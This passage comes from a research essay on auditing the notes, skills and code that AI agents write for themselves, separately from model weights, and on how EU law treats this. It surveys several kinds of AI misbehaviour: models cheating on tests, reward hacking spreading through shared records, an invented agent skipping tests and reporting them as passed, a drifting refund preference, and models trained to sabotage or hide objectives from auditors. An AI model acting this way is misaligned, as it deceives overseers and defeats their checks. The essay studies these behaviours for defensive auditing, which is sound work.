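*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, makes a more direct comparison. It gave 22 models the same 23 hacking challenges under three prompts: one with no rule against cheating, one with a short rule and one with a long list of prohibitions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no rule to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, but rose in four models. The models also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the testing system.

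Changing a few lines of scaffolding can therefore have a large effect on cheating, and the effect may vary by model. But the four increases are uncertain. The 1,518 runs are only enough for one run of each combination of model, challenge and prompt, so one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by 4.3 points.

### Writing good scaffolding and benefiting from it

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separate two abilities that ordinary tests of self-improvement combine. One is the ability to write useful changes to scaffolding, and the other is the ability to make use of them. They paired different proposers and executor models on three benchmarks and measured the gain for each pair:

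updating ability of a proposer = its average gain across three executors

benefit to an executor = its largest gain with any of three proposers

The choice of proposer made little difference. The best and worst of seven proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. In one case, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised an Opus agent's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

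This similarity weakens the idea that every proposer writes scaffolding in its own distinctive way, and gives some support to a third explanation, that the task largely determines what proposers write. But Lin and colleagues compared how useful the changes were, and two equally useful skills could still contain different unintended rules.

Executors differed much more. The table shows each one's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems, before any changes to the scaffolding, and its largest gain after them. The last two columns are from SkillsBench, a set of tasks that test the use of skills. The final column is the share of runs in which the model both opened a skill and followed its advice.

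| Executor | Starting success | Largest gain | Runs that opened a skill | Runs that opened and followed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points | 25.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points | 96.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points | 44.6% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points | 79.4% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points | 95.9% | 70.0% |
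| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points | 95.7% | 72.4% |

Medium-strength models clearly gained the most on the software problems, though the gains are somewhat overstated because each is the best of three results. The strongest models had less room to improve, while the weakest often failed to open the skills or to follow them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's score for following a skill fell from 0.52 just after opening it to 0.13 at the end of the task, compared with a fall from 0.89 to 0.80 for Opus 4.6.

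A small gain in score is weak evidence that scaffolding has little influence. Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6 points on the software problems but was the model most likely to follow a skill's instructions. If a skill contained an unintended rule, such as a preference for short patches, that rule would probably affect Opus far more often than Qwen3-32B. An auditor who tested a suspicious skill on a weak, cheap model might wrongly conclude that the skill was harmless.

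### What different models build from experience

Models also differ in what they build and whether they use it. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (*Agent Plasticity*, 2026) had models play chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. Between rounds, each model reviewed its games and revised a collection of notes, strategies and Python tools. Its weights stayed fixed and every game began with a fresh conversation, so only this collection could carry lessons forward.

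In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5 first scored 37.5% on held-out games and averaged 73.3% over the last five of 20 rounds. It wrote its own chess engine and repaired it after specific losses. Claude Opus 5 improved from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost zero to 36.9%. Several other models barely improved with the same number of chances to learn.

The researchers define plasticity as the improvement in score per dollar spent on learning:

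plasticity = (final score − starting score) / cost of learning.

The main reported version of the metric measures the gain up to the point where learning levels off. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 across the three board games, Opus 5 gained 233 and Fable 5 gained 57. The rankings did not hold in NetHack, where Claude Opus 5.5's average score roughly tripled over 40 rounds while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell.

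Some of the weaker results came from models not using what they had written. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna used no saved material in about 98% of the decisions where some was relevant, compared with 2% to 6% for four stronger models. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should load its saved move-picking program at once, but it kept spending its first steps listing and reading files.

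GPT-5.5 also began using its files less, even though the files had not changed. In the harder chess setting, it used them in at least 96% of relevant decisions in rounds 2 through 8, then in 32% to 50% from round 9 on. A single test of a model with its files may therefore not show how the model will behave later with the same files.

These results fit the idea that the weights shape which habits an agent develops. But each model used only the material it had built itself, so the experiments cannot separate the quality of the material from the model's skill in using it. As next steps, Singh and colleagues suggest removing or replacing the saved material and making controlled comparisons between models and materials.

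### The swap test

A swap test makes this comparison by running the same tasks with every combination of two models and two sets of scaffolding. Call the original model M and the new one M′, and the original scaffolding H and the new one H′. If p(M, H) is the share of runs in which the agent takes a shortcut, then:

effect of scaffolding = p(M, H′) − p(M, H)

effect of weights = p(M′, H) − p(M, H)

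effect of the combination = p(M′, H′) − p(M′, H) − p(M, H′) + p(M, H)

The following example is invented. A company retrains its coding model around the time that the agent evolves new scaffolding. The agent then starts to skip slow tests and report that they passed. The company runs each combination 200 times and finds these rates:

| | Original scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4% | 16% |
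| Retrained model | 10% | 34% |

The rate has risen by 30 points, from 4% to 34%. The new scaffolding alone adds 12 points, the new weights alone add 6, and combining them adds a further 12. An audit of the retrained model in its original scaffolding would have found a rate of 10%, less than a third of the rate in use.

Chance could produce some of this difference. The standard error, which measures the typical size of random variation in an estimate, is

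√[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 200] = 0.049,

or about 4.9 points for the combination. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 2 to 22 points. The company can be fairly confident that the combination matters, but not how much. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 750 runs for each combination. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of a few tasks would provide less information.

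The scaffolding's effect depends on the model. Replacing the scaffolding raises the rate by 12 points with the original model, but by 24 points (from 10% to 34%) with the retrained one. Saying that the scaffolding caused 40% of the 30-point rise would therefore be misleading, because that percentage uses only the 12-point figure.

The 12 points for the combination represent real additional shortcuts, but they may come from two separate influences that multiply, without any special interaction between the model and the scaffolding. The new scaffolding multiplies the odds of a shortcut (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 4.6, and the retraining multiplies them by about 2.7. Applying both to the starting odds gives a rate of 33.7%, almost exactly the observed rate.

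Yang and colleagues' search experiment has the same structure, with a meaningless tag in place of the scaffolding. An agent that had never seen the tag in training searched on 0.1% of the school mathematics problems when the tag was absent and 1.5% when it was present. For the agent trained with the tag, the rates were 0.9% and 40.1%. Of the total rise of 40 percentage points, the tag alone accounts for 1.4, the training alone for 0.8, and their interaction for 37.8. Either removing the tag or going back to the other model would have nearly eliminated the needless searches.

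Other results would point to a single source. The habit would be in the scaffolding if the rate rose with the new scaffolding whichever model used it, and in the weights if the rate rose with the new model in either scaffolding. Finding no effect is harder to interpret, because a model that never opens a skill cannot be influenced by it. Testers should therefore record whether each model read the scaffolding and could follow it.

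### Neutral text

New scaffolding often makes the prompt longer, so a swap test also needs the control used in the memory and skill experiments, which is neutral text of the same length.

Suppose neutral text raises the original model's rate from 4% to 13% in the invented example. Nine of the scaffolding's 12 points would then come from the added length and only three from its content. If neutral text left the rate at 4%, the content would explain the whole rise.

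Code scaffolding needs a different control, because neutral text cannot reproduce the effects of a program that calls the model ten times or hides some of its messages. The fairest comparison would keep the number of calls and the amount of information the same and remove only the suspected rule.

### Deleting the scaffolding

A tester can also delete the new scaffolding and let the same model start again on similar tasks. The result helps to show where the habit came from:

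| After deletion | Most likely source of the habit |
|---|---|
| It continues at once | The weights, or a copy of the advice that the tester missed |
| It stops and does not return | The deleted scaffolding, perhaps because of an unusual early experience |
| It stops, then returns with this model but not with others | The model's own tendency to write such rules |
| It stops, then returns with many models until someone corrects the score | The score |

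The tester should repeat the rebuilding several times. The refund habit that Shao and colleagues described developed after one well-rated refund, and the agent might not have that experience in another run. The tester should also present the new tasks in more than one order, as Ye and colleagues' results from shuffling tasks suggest.

The habit in the last row of the table can arise without the old scaffolding or any unusual tendency in the weights, because different models may independently discover a shortcut that the score rewards. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit the weaknesses in all four flawed training environments without being told to cheat. Those experiments changed the weights, but an evolution loop could apply the same pressure to scaffolding. Deleting a file or replacing the model would then help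 only temporarily, because the loop would reward the next version that found the shortcut.

However, six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not learn to cheat from a flawed score alone. A tester would need to rebuild the scaffolding with several models, under both the original score and a corrected one, to determine whether cheating comes from the flawed score or from a model that is unusually ready to exploit it.

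The closest large experiment, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), used 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

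The 33% must have come from the models and their instructions, because there was no earlier cheating to copy. The rise to 94% shows how much a record of cheating can strengthen an existing tendency. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected, so a memory that stores failed shortcuts as warnings could spread them.

Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Emptying the shared record did not remove the influence, presumably because the agents' own conversations still contained the earlier problem. A deletion test needs to clear those conversations as well as the saved files, or researchers may attribute to the weights a habit that is still in the prompt.

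### How premise 5 holds up

None of these studies ran a full swap test on a habit that an agent had written into its own scaffolding. Lin and colleagues came close, but they had each pair evolve its own version and did not move a finished version from one executor to another.

Still, the memory experiments support premise 5 when a model is tested in the simplest way, without a memory. The preference for refunds almost never appeared in that condition, so the test would have missed it. Yang and colleagues' agent also looked normal until the tag appeared in its prompt.

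The premise is weaker when a tester tries the model with sample memories. This kind of test can show which models are likely to pick up a preference from their notes, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of newer models illustrates. The preference a particular agent picks up depends on what its notes contain, so the test cannot predict it.

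## Whether to audit scaffolding separately from model weights

To find out what an agent's own notes make it do, someone has to examine or run the scaffolding it has built. Companies could do this in a separate audit or as part of the tests they already run on models and complete agents.

### The case for a separate audit

Scaffolding keeps changing after a company releases a model. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improving AI ranks the ways an agent can improve during use by how long the effects last. A revised answer disappears when the task ends, but changes to scaffolding "accumulate indefinitely". Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent developed its refund habit during use, so an approval given at release would soon have been out of date.

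People can also read scaffolding and undo changes to it. An auditor who suspects a note can delete it, rerun the same tasks and put it back if nothing changes. Removing a habit from the weights usually requires more training, which may also alter other behaviour.

Agents and users can share scaffolding, so one faulty file may affect many of them. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check an agent's actions for danger and keeps them in a library. Programs written with one model can be used with another. A single review of a shared file can also protect every agent that uses it.

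Finally, a test of the bare model never runs the scaffolding, so it would miss preferences like the one for refunds. But a test of the complete agent would run the scaffolding, at least as it was on the day of the test, so this is only an argument against testing the model by itself.

### How well auditors find objectives in the weights

Audits of weights for hidden objectives are more developed than audits of scaffolding, but their record is mixed. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model they had trained to exploit reward models. The teams did not know its objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed.

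Scaffolding's closest equivalent to training data is the record of the runs that led an agent to write its notes. A company can simply keep this record, whereas outside auditors rarely see a model's training data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They then questioned it indirectly, by having it write the user's next message or complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues had found that these methods revealed something about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. In the replication, the methods almost never worked once the model had learned to conceal its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited the biases, but they did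 not test whether auditors could use it to work out the objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) was a larger test. It trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it when asked. It used four training methods for each behaviour, producing 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and could make up to ten guesses, one of which had to be right. The investigator succeeded about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation and just over 50% with the best tools, which had another model write a wide range of test prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped mainly with easier cases. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator overlooked or misread.

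In one of the 14 behaviours, which depended on context, the model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator found this by having the model write messages as if it were the user. The model had trained on conversations with Anthropic researchers, so it wrote messages from people who said they worked there, and these messages triggered the praise. This method works because the trigger is in the weights, so it could not recover a preference that appears only when the prompt contains an agent's own notes, which the model has never trained on.

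*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models used for clinical questions and found that conversational audits succeeded more often when the model readily stated its bias (a correlation of 0.79). This could help or hinder an auditor of scaffolding. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its satisfaction target as the reason for issuing refunds, so its output pointed to the cause. But if code selects which notes the model sees, with no sign of this in its context, the model cannot report the selection when questioned.

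Of these tests, the closest to a company's actual practice comes from Anthropic, which audits its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the models, and he classified all five correctly.

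The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It correctly marked sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared from its overall summary and average scores. Scaffolding audits that rely on averages could fail in the same way, since a bad skill may affect only the few tasks that retrieve it. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models that do.

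### Objections and replies

A model and its scaffolding produce behaviour together, so finding each safe on its own does not show that the combination is safe. The same memories made GPT-5.2 behave unsafely but not Claude Sonnet 4.5. Habits in the weights also depend on scaffolding. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs had been trained on Claude Code sessions. On coding work unrelated to Anthropic, they committed more sabotage in Claude Code than in tasks that used other scaffolding. These tasks may have differed in other ways, but an auditor who tested the saboteurs only in unfamiliar scaffolding could have underestimated how much sabotage they would commit.

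Under this objection, an auditor cannot approve a part in isolation but can still reject one. Code that replaces every measured accuracy with 1.0 is faulty whichever model runs it. A skill that sends private settings to an outside address should be removed even if the current agent never retrieves it, because another agent might. A scaffolding audit is therefore a useful screen before tests of the whole system, but it cannot replace them.

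Readable text can also hide a shortcut that looks like good practice. One agent used sound advice about checking files to justify cutting its training short. The best automated auditors found most of the tampering that Wang, Zhang and Shao planted, but each of those edits broke a clear rule. An instruction like "When in doubt, be strict" breaks no rule, so an auditor that looks only for violations will pass it.

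Such a line is still worth reading because it suggests what to test, in this case how the agent treats borderline work. Without the notes, the auditor would have to guess which of many possible preferences to look for, and AuditBench shows that this kind of search often fails.

Checking each action at run time is an alternative to the audit. It defends well against actions that are always wrong, such as putting a phone in a microwave, whether the cause is in the weights, the notes or the user's request. But the guard that Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested still let many prohibited actions through, and a guard that checks one refund at a time cannot detect that the agent gives too many. Counting refunds over hundreds of conversations would reveal the change, but the company would still need to find the cause.

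Run-time checks may themselves be self-written scaffolding, in which case they need auditing too. EVOLVE reports that for two of the models, on average more than 20% of the first drafts of the safety tools it wrote contained security weaknesses. For one model, the share reached 50% in tasks involving connected devices.

The last objection is that the weights or the score may recreate whatever an auditor removes, such as the LiveMath shortcut that all three optimizers found. A single audit does little about this. Repeated audits help more, because an auditor who sees a rule keep coming back knows to correct the score or try another proposer. Deleting the rule at least stops the harm in the meantime.

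### Four ways to divide the work

A company could audit the weights, the scaffolding, the whole system at release, or the whole system at release and every later change to the scaffolding. Each option leaves something out:

| What auditors examine | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Habits that appear without saved material, and a general tendency to follow notes | Preferences that depend on this agent's notes, skills or code |
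| Scaffolding only | Written shortcuts, tampering, unsafe steps and items of unknown origin | Habits in the weights, and effects that arise only when a model reads the material |
| Whole system at release | Bad behaviour by the released pair, whatever its source | Anything the agent writes later, and behaviour whose trigger the tests lack |
| Whole system at release, plus each later scaffolding change | The same behaviour at release, and many new faults soon after they appear | Slow drift, and bad combinations with models that the tests leave out |

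The last option covers the most, but the amount of testing it requires depends on what auditors do with each change. Suppose a company uses 5 models and its agents produce 40 versions of their scaffolding, which makes 200 pairs of model and scaffolding. Testing every pair with 200 runs each, as in the earlier hypothetical swap test, would take 40,000 runs.

The company could instead test the first version with all five models and each of the 39 later versions with only one. This would take 8,800 runs to test 44 pairs, and would leave the other 156 pairs untested. If version 23 were harmful only with one of the four models it was not tested with, the auditors would miss it. Testing every tenth version with all five models would add 16 pairs, for a total of 60, and would catch a harmful combination if the harmful material was still in the scaffolding at the next full test.

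Auditors need to run the complete new version, which contains all the earlier notes and the latest one. Reading the changes without running them would take even less work, but it would miss problems that arise from several items together, as with the refund records.

Slow drift needs a different comparison. Suppose each version raises the share of conversations that end in a refund by one percentage point, from a starting rate of about 40%. With 200 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring versions is about

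√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 200] = 0.05,

or 5 points, so a rise of one point would be lost in the noise. After 20 versions the rise is 20 points, or four standard errors, and easy to see. Auditors should therefore compare each version with the released one as well as with the version just before it.

Even a test of the right pair of scaffolding and model weights can miss rare behaviour. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 runs.

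### What a scaffolding audit would contain

Auditors would start by listing every prompt, note, skill, tool and piece of control code. For each item, they would record which model wrote it, when, after which tasks, and which later items the agent based on it. Without this record, auditors may be unable to trace a fault, as Wang, Zhang and Shao found with ADAS. The four-team game also suggests that knowing where a behaviour came from helps auditors identify it. This support is indirect, because neither study compared scaffolding audits with and without a record of origin.

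The inventory should also state when each skill is safe to use. *SKILLHARNESS* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents usually learn skills from successful runs, which can include unsafe steps. Its system stores each general skill with a record of what worked, lessons from failures, and conditions that must hold before the agent may use it, such as the user's agreement before any data is submitted. Compared with existing methods, the system reduced the proportion of unsafe learned skills by 57.1% and raised task success by an average of 19%. It also changed how agents select and combine skills, so the recorded conditions may not explain all of the improvement in success.

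The next step is to review each change before the agent can rely on it. EVOLVE provides the most direct evidence for this step, because a separate auditing agent checks each new safety tool and sends faulty ones back for repair. The share of tools with weaknesses fell from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tools with the DeepSeek model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tools with GPT-4o. These rates are uncertain because a language model judged which tools were faulty, using ten standard categories of security weakness. The experiment covered only coding faults, so it does not show that a reviewer would notice a preference.

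The auditor would then run the new version on tasks in altered formats, as CHASE does, to look for shortcuts. The evidence for this step is good for shortcuts that researchers planted, as on Syn-Ledger, but weaker for real documents and software. The auditor would also add choices between outcomes that earn the same reward, to look for preferences. Shao and colleagues' comparisons with and without a memory show that simple behavioural tests can expose a tendency to favour refunds.

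An auditor should run a swap test in any new domain or on any new model before anyone moves scaffolding to it. When Xia and colleagues moved evolved scaffolding to other software tasks, success dropped, so results from the old domain are not enough. Yang, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a meaningless tag shows that comparing all four combinations can distinguish a trigger in the prompt from a habit in the weights. None of the experiments described so far has tried a swap test on habits that agents write themselves, so its value for those habits is still inferred.

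Quarantine means keeping a new item out of the shared library until it passes these checks. EVOLVE does this with its tools, so its results are some evidence that quarantine protects against faulty code. There is no comparable evidence that it stops preferences, and it would miss the one in the refund records, because each record would pass by itself and the preference would appear only after several had left quarantine. Strict screening can also make an agent less useful, as SafeEvolve's lower completion rate on harmless tasks shows.

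If a fault gets through, deleting the faulty item is often not enough. The agent may then lack information it needs, as in the StateWise experiment, or its conversations may still carry the fault's influence, as in Vaid's. A rollback should therefore restore the last correct version of the item, clear current conversations and, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did in their permission experiment, recalculate any scores that depended on the fault. Each experiment supports one part of this procedure, but none tested a full rollback of evolved scaffolding.

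### What companies report about scaffolding

Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows that Anthropic's audits already include some scaffolding, because many of the most revealing conversations took place in Claude Code. But the audit looked for sabotage from the weights and did not examine notes or skills an agent had built up over weeks of use.

Tests for dangerous capabilities also use scaffolding, but for a different purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' published reports on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 with a European code of practice. It looks at whether testers gave a model enough time, tools and scaffolding to show everything it can do. A tester with that aim will pick the scaffolding that brings out the highest performance, whereas an auditor looking for unintended preferences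 needs the scaffolding the agent actually uses, including notes that make it perform worse.

Chen and colleagues identify measurement good enough for governance as the least studied area of self-improvement research. Companies that wanted to report on self-written scaffolding would therefore have few established measures to use.

### How EU law treats models and systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Its introductory text, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components of systems but not as systems on their own. A model becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is a system, so both sets of rules apply.

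*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the duties of a model's provider from those of a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. Self-written scaffolding is part of the agent, so responsibility for it may lie with a company that has never seen how the model was trained.

The boundary between model and system is less clear in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that laws assign different duties to model providers and system providers, but older definitions of "model" and "system" fit current language models poorly. For example, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models and "not AI systems", yet its glossary counts versions with access to different tools as versions of one model.

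The Code, which independent experts drafted, asks model providers to look beyond the weights in several ways:

- They must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".
- If they use the model in their own products, they must monitor it there.
- They must update their safety report if a material change in the model's tools, computing power or use in other systems undermines their case that its risks are acceptable.
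- They must keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, as far as they know.

It also lists a model's ability to improve itself or modify "its own implementation environment" as a possible source of serious risk. An agent that rewrites its own scaffolding is doing something close to this.

These measures are closest to the third option in the table, an audit of the whole system at release, with further checks when something important changes. They do not require a review of each saved note or skill. One new note is unlikely to be a material change, but a thousand might be, and the Code does not set a threshold. It generally requires an updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, but an agent could go wrong between reports, since Shao and colleagues' agent took no more than 60 conversations to do so.

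The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls it an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The legal duties behind the Code are binding, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of human control.

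An agent's provider faces the strictest rules only if the agent's use counts as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues place an agent that screens job applicants in this category, where a note such as "Borderline guidance defaults to REJECT" would matter a great deal. An ordinary customer-service agent that gives refunds must mainly meet transparency and data-protection rules, so the strictest rules would not cover the best-documented preference in a self-written memory.

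The Act recognizes that a system may adapt after release, and Nannini and colleagues take this to include accumulating memory. It is hard to decide when adaptation becomes a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change the provider did not plan for in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They recommend that providers start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This would show what the agent can do, but an auditor would also need the list of notes, skills and code to find out why it acts as it does.

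High-risk requirements will apply to some systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.
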